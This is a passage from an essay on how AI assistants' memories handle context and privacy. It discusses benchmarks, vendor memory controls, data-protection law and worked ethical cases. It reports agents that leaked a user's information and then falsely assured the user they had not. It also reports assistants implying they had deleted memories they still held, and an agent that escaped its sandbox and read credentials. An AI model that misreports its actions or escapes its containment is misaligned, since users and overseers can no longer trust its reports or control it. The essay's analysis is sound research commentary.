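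All these remedies treat disclosure as a risk, but people also tell others about themselves to make friends or win support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, built an agent that tries to limit the risk while still disclosing for these social purposes. One component assesses the conversation and the relationship. A second plans how much to reveal and when, a third retrieves only the facts needed for that plan, and a fourth writes the reply.

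When another person pressed for information, a model acting as judge gave this delegate 4.52 out of 5 for protecting privacy, compared with 4.20 for a single GPT-4o agent told to do the same job. The delegate scored slightly lower for suiting the conversation, 4.73 compared with 4.80. But fifty people who read three such conversations rated the delegate higher on suitability, 4.11 compared with 3.35. In two conversations where the delegate had a reason to share information, people rated the two agents almost equally on suitability.

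Five conversations are too few to support firm conclusions, and the raters were reading about other people's secrets. Their disagreement with the model judge still matters, because nearly all the benchmarks use a model for at least some of their scoring.

A badly chosen disclosure can also cost the user money. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for a user, adding one revealing sentence reduced the user's gain by about 0.3 on a normalised scale, even when the parties reached a deal. A set of safeguards reduced one small model's breaches of duty by 7 percentage points, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, so a user might reasonably prefer the agent without the safeguards.

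### Whose norms the tests apply

All these scores depend on someone's judgment about which facts belong in which messages. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who test language models borrow the vocabulary of contextual integrity but leave out much of the theory. Most of the nine earlier projects they reviewed specified all five parameters of an information flow. But all nine used laws, policies, general directives or people's stated preferences in place of actual social norms, and none assessed whether the norms were legitimate.

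*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that, on this theory, a norm is legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its setting. A legitimate norm may not be the one people prefer. Many patients might object if a doctor reported their infection to the authorities, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that such reports serve public health. A survey such as the one by Tran and colleagues shows only what people prefer, even if it varies all five parameters.

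The objection predates CIMemories but also applies to it. The labels in CIMemories come from one model simulating three attitudes to privacy. The tasks name a recipient and a purpose, but the memories usually don't record the condition under which the user shared a fact.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) says that benchmarks tend to reduce context to the wording of a task, such as writing to a boss or chatting with a friend. In its experiments, agents became more likely to share sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single privacy tool can suit every use of a general-purpose model. They want researchers to test such tools one context at a time.

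No direct reply to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu seems to have appeared, but the design of CIMemories offers a partial one. CIMemories keeps only unanimous labels, which limits the test to flagrant cases. People can tell without a full theory of legitimacy that an emergency room has no use for the details of a withheld bonus. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that these shortcomings don't make the earlier work obsolete.

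This supports using the test to catch gross errors, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a model with a low score respects people's contexts. The three characters may agree because GPT-5 played them all and makes the same mistakes in each role. The scores also leave out the facts the characters disagreed about, which are the ones on which a user would most need good judgement. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model's answer about an information flow can change when someone rewords the question.

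Invented users also have no front to protect. A label that marks a divorce as inappropriate to share with a landlord can't account for a landlord who is also the tenant's cousin. The profiles contain an unusual amount of trouble. The ChatGPT users whom Dash and colleagues studied had about 32 saved memories each, many of them harmless, while an invented user has 147 facts that stem largely from three major events. Since no recipient exists, nobody can find out whether the landlord would have noticed a stray sentence about the divorce or thought less of the tenant for it.

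### What this means for the third prediction

The court cases counted against the prediction that exposure would come mainly when an assistant writes or acts in front of other people. But the tests show that exposure can happen this way, even without an attacker. When given a user's secrets and asked to write to someone, many models include some of the secrets in the message.

The tests can't show that this is the main route, because that would require knowing how many messages real agents send, what the agents can see when writing them, and how often someone seizes or publishes a chat instead. They make the prediction more plausible than the court cases alone did, but nobody has confirmed it.

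Real users may also catch mistakes when they approve a message, whereas the tests generally score whatever the model writes. But approving messages doesn't help if the agent reveals information through its actions. In *AgentTell* (2026), an agent browsing for a user opened a help page meant for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's plan to the website. The agent then assured the user that it had not shared the plan's name. Agents gave similar assurances in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which they had leaked information.

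## How assistants should separate contexts, and when they should not

An assistant can't put a fact into the wrong message if the model never receives it. So when a company decides what a model receives by default, it also decides how separate to keep the parts of a user's life. Announcements and help pages are good evidence of what a company chose, but weaker evidence of how its product behaves.

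### One memory for chat and for Cowork

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's chat began sharing a memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer jobs such as drafting reports, on 25 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone who plans a conference in chat, so that Cowork has the headcount, city and speakers when it prepares the budget. Information from Cowork also carries over to chat. The memory is shared only when Cowork runs in the cloud.

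Memory is on by default for individuals, but an organisation has to turn it on for its staff. This leaves the decision at work to a compliance team, as The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out, but people at home have no such team.

By default, Claude does not save facts about health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. A user who is tired of explaining a gluten allergy can let Claude save such facts, and then sees a notice each time it does. Claude does not save some facts even if the user asks, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. According to The Next Web, David Gewirtz of ZDNET objects that a warning at every mention may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help.

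The default sorts facts by subject, but people sort them by audience. For the teacher who performs comedy as Dot Marlowe, it would keep her antidepressant out of Claude's memory and let her comedy in, although the comedy is what could discredit her at school. Claude also couldn't draw on the antidepressant in later chats about her health, where she might want it to. A list of sensitive subjects is still a sensible precaution for a company that doesn't know a user's audiences, because facts about health or religion can hurt people in front of many audiences.

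A less noticeable change is that deleting a chat now leaves the memory entries Claude made from it, which the user has to delete separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Under Claude's older memory, deleting a chat also removed it from the summary of the user. Claude also now writes entries during the chat, which The Next Web argues removes the pause in which a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. The old system didn't ask for approval either, but a user who regretted a chat could delete it and what Claude remembered from it in one step.

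### What the other switches do

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users group chats into projects. Each Claude project automatically has its own memory. In ChatGPT, users have to choose separate memory when they create a project, by changing a setting from "Default" to "Project-only", as TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explains. With that setting, chats in the project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them.

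Other switches block only the use of memories or only the saving of new ones, and their names don't make clear which. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* originally said that temporary chats wouldn't use memory. Since late August 2026, according to Notebookcheck (2026), users have chosen "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before the first message. A personalized temporary chat can use existing memories but adds none. An unpersonalized one neither uses nor adds memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy of either kind of chat for up to 30 days for safety, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

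Google's switch works the other way round. Gemini, its assistant, has an optional feature, Personal Intelligence, that uses past chats and connected Google apps and is on at the start of each new chat. Turning it off for one chat stops Gemini from using personal facts in that chat, but Google warns that Gemini may still use what the person types there to personalise another chat. Preventing that requires a temporary chat.

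On Sunday the teacher wants to keep the comedy out of her algebra chat, and on Monday she wants to keep anything about the tablets out of her chats for the rest of the week. If she turned Google's switch off but didn't use a temporary chat, she would be protected on Sunday but not on Monday.

OpenAI has also tried keeping personal memory out of conversations that include other people. ChatGPT's group chats, which began as a pilot in November 2025, let a user invite friends or colleagues into a conversation with the assistant. OpenAI promised in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that it would not share the user's personal memory with anyone in the group. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT did not use that memory in group chats or create new memories from them, and that the company planned to explore finer controls. However, adding someone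 to an existing chat copied that chat into the new group, so anything private already in it presumably came along.

The rule would have stopped Liv from telling its owner's friends about his family call, but also from answering their question about whether he was free for lunch. OpenAI no longer lets people create or join group chats in ChatGPT. It began retiring them on 9 July 2026 to simplify the product, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Less than three months later, the company launched Dots, which can use what ChatGPT remembers about a user's work while dealing with other people. Meta likewise intends Muse to draw on a user's other conversations.

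### What OpenAI asks of its models

Switches determine what information a model can see, and companies also write rules for what the model should do with it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully do so. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI has since revised the spec twice. The revisions mainly concern teenagers and how a model should handle false premises.

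Under the 2025 version, the assistant should treat private content from a user's messages, files and connected apps as confidential unless something indicates otherwise. Before sending such content to anyone on the user's behalf, it should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable and within the user's request. Changing a file's sharing settings also counts as a disclosure. If a tool can record where information came from and how to handle it, the assistant should pass those details along, which comes close to preserving a transmission principle.

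These questions help with the teacher's email, but they don't settle whether to mention the medication. The parent is trustworthy, and giving a reason for avoiding eight in the morning could seem reasonable and within the task. The assistant also has to recognize that parents are not usually told about a teacher's medication.

Under another rule, the assistant should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details when helping people make decisions. In OpenAI's example, a proof gets the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By the same principle, an assistant helping the teacher decide whether to apply for promotion would have to ignore Dot's drinking.

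### Four designs for one teacher

Suppose the teacher also asks on Friday, while working on her routine, whether St John's wort would calm her before a gig. This herbal remedy can interact dangerously with many antidepressants. The table compares how four designs would probably handle that question and two earlier problems, the joke in her lesson plan and the parent who wanted to meet on Thursday.

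| Design | Dot's joke in the lesson plan | Reply to the parent | St John's wort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory with user controls | Can appear until she removes it | Can mention the tablets and the gig | Can warn her, if the tablets are in memory |
| Separate memories for school, comedy and health | Stays out | Can't mention either, but may accept the night of the gig | No warning from memory |
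| Relevance check before using a fact | May pass, since a joke can suit a lesson | May pass, since both facts explain her answer | Warns her |
| Visible note of each fact's source | Appears, marked as coming from a comedy chat | Helps only if she reads the draft | Shows her which chat the warning relies on |

User controls work best after something has gone wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. The teacher wouldn't think of using it until she had seen an unwelcome reference. The option also applies in every context, so using it for the tablets might make the warning about St John's wort less likely.

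Separate memories prevent the most embarrassing mistakes but can cause scheduling conflicts. An assistant that can't see a user's gig may book a meeting with a parent at the same time. Office calendars have long avoided this problem by showing colleagues that someone is busy but not why. Separate memories could likewise share a conclusion, such as "not free on Thursday evening", without the reason.

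Taheri and colleagues' participants seem to have wanted assistants to check whether a fact is relevant to the task, but an assistant also has to check whether the fact is suitable for its recipient. The tablets are relevant to an early meeting, but she still wouldn't want the parent to hear about them. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, an instruction to consider the recipient greatly reduced leaks.

Noting the source of the information used in an answer makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. With such a note, Carrigan wouldn't have had to wonder why ChatGPT kept describing the wrong book. ChatGPT can list past chats, files and emails under an answer, and Claude links to the old chats it refers to. Google says only that Gemini will "try" to explain which connected sources it used. OpenAI warns that its list may leave out some of what shaped an answer, so an empty list doesn't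 show that the answer used nothing personal. OpenAI is right to omit the list when someone shares a chat by link, because a note such as "from your chat about antidepressants" would itself leak private information.

The best arrangement for her probably combines several of these: separate memories for school and comedy, a health memory that the assistant consults whenever she asks about something she might take, and a check on the recipient before anything goes out. But few users will set this up themselves, judging by the same interviews. An assistant could suggest the boundary instead. For instance, when she first writes as Dot, it could ask whether to keep that work separate.

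### The case for one memory

The best argument for a single memory is that people often don't know which facts matter. The teacher can mention the tablets again if she realises St John's wort might react with them. If she doesn't, she has no reason to bring them up, and an assistant whose comedy memory contains only jokes may tell her the dose without warning her about a possible reaction. Separation works only as well as the user's judgement of what is relevant, and people ask for advice because they lack that judgement.

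Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, makes a similar argument about health care. Patients have to repeat their symptoms, medicines, allergies and past treatments to one service after another, often while they are ill or under stress. Those with the most to repeat, such as the disabled users who were glad of an assistant's memory, are likely to find it hardest.

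A careful assistant could ask "Are you taking anything else?", as a pharmacist does. The teacher can answer in one sentence, and she decides what to disclose. Asking works well for known dangers such as drug interactions, but poorly for connections that nobody thinks to ask about. If she complained of exhaustion in one chat and planned four late gigs in another, a friend who knew about both might see the problem before she did.

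A single memory is also easier to correct. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's outdated name once, and the assistant uses the right name in every later conversation. With five separate memories, she might have to make the correction five times, and if she missed one, the assistant could use the old name when writing to the client.

Portability is the other main benefit Stanford HAI claims. In one of its examples, a pupil who switches mathematics programs lets the new one read a record of what she has mastered, so she doesn't have to start again. Without such a record, each company keeps its own picture of the user, and she loses it when she leaves. Anthropic already offers an experimental way to move memories between Claude and other assistants. A careless transfer would move Dot along with the algebra, but recording the origin of every entry would make it possible to keep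 them apart.

Stanford HAI asks for such records. Each entry would include its source, its date and a measure of confidence, and would show whether the user stated the fact or a model inferred it. An app would receive only what its task required. For example, a new clinic could see a child's vaccinations and nothing else, and the family could later check who had looked. The memory would be a single store with many restricted views. This would give the teacher most of what she wants from separation, if somebody decided where the restrictions should fall. The workshop left open whether permission should apply to a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session.

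### The case for keeping memories apart

Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, doubts that companies will separate contexts well. People may use the same tool to write work emails, interpret a blood test and plan a budget. She asks what would stop it from using all of this when they want career advice, or when an agent negotiates with a life insurer for them. Even if only the user reads the career advice, it can suffer if the assistant quietly steers someone with a bad blood test away from demanding jobs.

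Companies have a financial reason to separate contexts only loosely. Bogen argues that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company can keep its customers by holding memories that a rival lacks. Her team also tested the controls meant to protect users. Sometimes an assistant suggested that it had removed a memory and admitted only under further questioning that it still had the information. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT couldn't, so it is hard to know how common the fault was. But xAI, the maker of the assistant Grok, had evidently run into the same problem, since it instructed Grok never to confirm that it had forgotten something.

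A separate memory limits the damage when a control fails. If the comedy memory isn't available during school work, the teacher doesn't have to trust the assistant not to mention it. Separation also limits what an intruder or a misbehaving agent can reach, which matters more when the agent can act. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 researchers found Cowork could read passwords and other credentials on a Mac after escaping the closed environment it was meant to run in.

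In his 1975 essay *Why Privacy Is Important*, the philosopher James Rachels gave a reason for separation that applies even when nothing goes wrong. He asked why people mind being observed when they have nothing embarrassing to hide, and answered that relationships differ partly in what the people in them know about each other. A friend, an employer and a doctor each have a claim to different information, and someone who couldn't control who knew what could not have all three relationships. Two close friends talk differently when an acquaintance joins them, because their usual way of talking is part of their friendship.

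This explains the French Canadian priests better than a theory of secrets could, because meeting parishioners at the beach would have changed the priests' relationship with them. Similarly, the teacher can want her pupils' parents to know her only as a teacher without being ashamed of Dot.

Jeffrey Reiman objected in 1976 that Rachels had made friendship depend too much on who knows what. People tell a psychoanalyst things they would hesitate to tell a friend, but this doesn't make them closer to the analyst. Reiman thought that what matters in a friendship is that the friends care about each other. His objection seems right, and it means the teacher can tell an assistant everything without devaluing what she tells her friends. Rachels's argument therefore gives her little reason to keep facts from the assistant, but a good reason to decide for herself what the assistant passes on to people.

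### Whether separate selves lack integrity

Mark Zuckerberg's remark that having two identities shows a lack of integrity can be turned into a more serious argument. Someone who is different with every audience may have no settled commitments, and may keep audiences apart to avoid being held to account. A landlord who is charming to the housing inspector and brutal to the tenants relies on the inspector and tenants never talking to each other. On this view, an assistant makes people worse if it helps them keep their different selves separate, and would help them by bringing those selves together.

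Rachels rejected the idea that people who behave differently with their children, their employees and their mothers-in-law are wearing masks over one true self. A father who is playful at home and businesslike at work can be sincere in both places. Integrity requires his conduct in each place to fit his values, which may include both play and good order.

The landlord fails for a different reason. The inspector relies on the false claim that the tenants are well treated. Parents rely on the teacher to be sober and careful with their children, and nothing about Dot makes that untrue, since the audience at the club knows the drinking is a joke. If the teacher really drank in the stationery cupboard, the parents would have a right to know, and keeping the two audiences apart would conceal a wrong.

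Goffman's account can't distinguish the landlord from the teacher, because both use the same technique. It does show that separating audiences is ordinary and often kind, so the practice isn't suspicious in itself. Whether a particular separation is honest also depends on what each audience is relying on and what it stands to lose.

### Purpose limitation

The case for separating contexts resembles a rule in European data protection law called purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then use the data in a way incompatible with them. A shop that takes an address to deliver a sofa can't simply pass it to a credit rating company.

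A new use can still be lawful. Unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the company has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Health data have extra protection, and a company will often need the person's explicit consent to use them.

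Most of these factors weigh against using the teacher's health question when writing her email. Asking about side effects has little to do with arranging a parents' meeting. She asked in what felt like a private consultation, the subject was her health, and the information could reach her head teacher. If answering health questions and writing school emails are different purposes, the provider would find it hard to justify using information about her tablets in the email.

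However, the company writes the description of the purpose. As KC and colleagues point out, "personalised assistance" covers both conversations. European regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, and "personalised assistance" looks open to the same criticism. Still, a person who turns on memory wants the assistant to use facts from one chat in another, so a company could reasonably reply that carrying them over is the service itself.

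Purpose limitation is therefore weaker than contextual integrity, which takes its norms from the setting rather than from a company's description. It also mainly binds organisations, since the regulation exempts individuals' purely personal activities. But the teacher's school email isn't purely personal, because it contains facts about pupils and parents, which the school collected to teach. When she connects her own assistant to it, the school has to ask whether that use is compatible with teaching, even if the assistant never reveals anything about her.

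### A danger mentioned in another chat

Suppose a man says on Monday that he wants to hurt his former girlfriend, and on Friday, in a new chat, asks when her gym closes. Friday's question is harmless on its own, so an assistant that keeps the two chats strictly apart will answer it.

OpenAI has made an exception for such cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, apart from ordinary memory, and uses them only for a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT can still use earlier chats this way when memory is off or the user is in an unpersonalized temporary chat.

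In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company does not give the rates before the change, so we can't tell from these figures how often ChatGPT still misses the danger. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how ChatGPT treats someone whom a note wrongly marks as dangerous, such as a novelist who was plotting a fictional murder.

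Goffman's account explains why the man spoke freely and why he would expect discretion, but it does not set a limit on that discretion. The limit has to come from a principle about preventing serious harm, such as the one California's supreme court applied in *Tarasoff* (1976), when it held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person.

If the assistant refuses the man's question on Friday because of the threat he made on Monday, it keeps his confidence, since nobody else learns of the threat. Telling the police would break that confidence, and should require much stronger evidence that the danger is real and near. If the man asked for a friendly message to find out where the woman now lives, writing it would help him deceive her, and keeping his confidence would not justify that.

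Both systems can miss lesser dangers. The teacher's question about St John's wort involves neither self-harm nor violence, so a warning would have to draw on ordinary memory. If she had turned that off for privacy, ChatGPT could still use a threat she had once made but would have no stored record of her tablets. Most people would probably accept the exception for threats, and many might want one for medication if it were offered.

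### Two ages or two professions

A user who says she is 34 in one chat may say she is 15 in another. She may have lied in either, or she may be a teacher testing how a worksheet reads to a pupil, a novelist, or a mother asking on behalf of her son. The teacher who plays Dot Marlowe, a twice-divorced character, may never have married.

In Goffman's account, people claim different things in front of different audiences, and often everyone involved understands why. A contradiction between two chats is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. An assistant that confronted the user with it would be like the teacher who turns up among a young man's tough friends. To keep the user's confidence, the assistant should not mention the other chat when it doesn't matter which claim is true.

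If a user who said last week that he was a plumber now claims to be a nurse to get information about dangerous doses, the assistant has to decide how far to rely on the claim. That should depend on how much harm a false claim could do. It doesn't matter if he is lying when the question is about night shifts, but it could kill someone if the answer explains how to give a fatal injection. In the second case, the assistant should give an answer that would be safe for a plumber too, which it can do without accusing him of lying.

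Memory makes this harder because it can record a user's claim as a fact. The entry "User is a nurse" looks the same whether the user has worked on a ward for twenty years or said so once to get past a refusal. An entry such as "said he was a nurse when asking about doses" would be more useful, and is the kind of record Stanford HAI recommends.

Mistaking a child for an adult may harm the child, which is worse than annoying an adult by treating them as a teenager. This favours caution when the signs of a user's age conflict, and giving adults a way to prove their age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's summary, ChatGPT should refuse to help teenagers conceal harm and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It can still keep a confidence, since a girl who asks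 how to talk to her parents about a boyfriend is entitled to some privacy from them. But helping her hide cuts on her arms would deceive the people who could protect her.

### A degree she never finished

Suppose the teacher once mentioned that she left university before finishing her mathematics degree, and now wants an application for head of mathematics that lists the degree. Goffman's account of service specialists fits this case, with the teacher as the client, the application as her front, and the unfinished degree as destructive information. But his account doesn't explain why the assistant should refuse to list the degree.

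Goffman noticed that people treat such claims differently from others. They can check whether someone graduated in law, whereas a claim to be a music lover is only more or less true, and they condemn someone who poses as a doctor more harshly than someone who poses as a tramp. But he was describing what audiences resent. The assistant should refuse because the school would rely on a false statement in choosing who runs its mathematics teaching, which would harm its pupils and the honest applicants.

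American lawyers must generally keep what a client tells them confidential, and a separate rule forbids them to help the client commit fraud. Similarly, the assistant should neither write that she has the degree nor tell the school that she doesn't. It could suggest that she write "studied mathematics", give the dates and state plainly that she left before graduating. It could also leave out her university years if the school hasn't asked about them.

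Withholding a fact is sometimes wrong. The cancer survivor described by KC and colleagues had a legal right not to tell the insurer about the illness, so an assistant that kept it off the form would have been protecting a confidence. A bus driver who hides seizures from an employer has no such right, because the passengers' safety depends on the employer knowing. An assistant must therefore use the law and the norms of the setting to judge whether the listener has a legitimate claim to the fact. It can't judge this from the separation alone, since Fatih used separate accounts to keep several kinds of female friends apart, and a swindler borrowing money from three fiancées would do the same.

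Lawyers may sometimes reveal a client's fraud to prevent serious financial loss. An assistant has less justification for doing so, because its stored information may be a guess or one of Dot's jokes. It should raise the discrepancy with the teacher herself, who may have finished the degree since then.

If school, health and comedy each have a separate memory, the assistant may never notice the discrepancy between what a user says in each. That is a drawback, but it doesn't make the assistant an accomplice, any more than a typist who copies out a false application is one. Under OpenAI's similar rule on wrongdoing, the assistant should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in a different context. Otherwise, it should assume good intentions and not question users about their purposes to decide whether to refuse. An assistant that searched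 all of someone's past chats for reasons to distrust them would catch more liars, but users couldn't safely confide in it.

### Two people on one account

All these designs assume that an account belongs to one person. OpenAI ties memories to each account, so a husband and wife who share an account also share its memories. Suppose she asks one evening how to leave him and mentions some flats she likes, and the next day he asks for ideas for the weekend. If the assistant suggests viewing those flats, it reveals the plan she most needed to hide from him.

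In Goffman's terms, a couple who share an assistant account are a team in front of their guests and an audience for each other when they are alone. The account is a back region that both can enter. The usual remedies make the problem worse. A list of memories helps a sole user check what the assistant has stored, but on a shared account it shows the husband what his wife has said. A note under his answer naming the chat it came from does the same.

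Discreet replies can't protect her if he can open the chat history. She needs her own login, and until she has one, an unpersonalized temporary chat that she doesn't save is safer than an ordinary one. An assistant can help by mentioning this when someone raises a subject such as leaving a violent partner, and by not volunteering intimate facts when someone else seems to be typing. If he asks what she has been discussing, it should decline to say, although on a shared account he may infer from the refusal that there is something to find.

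Declining keeps her confidence. If he pretends to be her and asks for an email cancelling her appointment with a solicitor, the assistant should refuse if it has reason to suspect that he is typing, because the email would help him deceive both women. Goffman's theory doesn't settle which of them has the better claim to the record. The person who pays for the account may legally own it, but the risk of violence to her outweighs his claim as a subscriber. Parents differ because they are responsible for their children, and OpenAI lets a parent manage some of the memory controls on a teenager's linked account. But a parent can manage what an assistant remembers without reading what the teenager told it.
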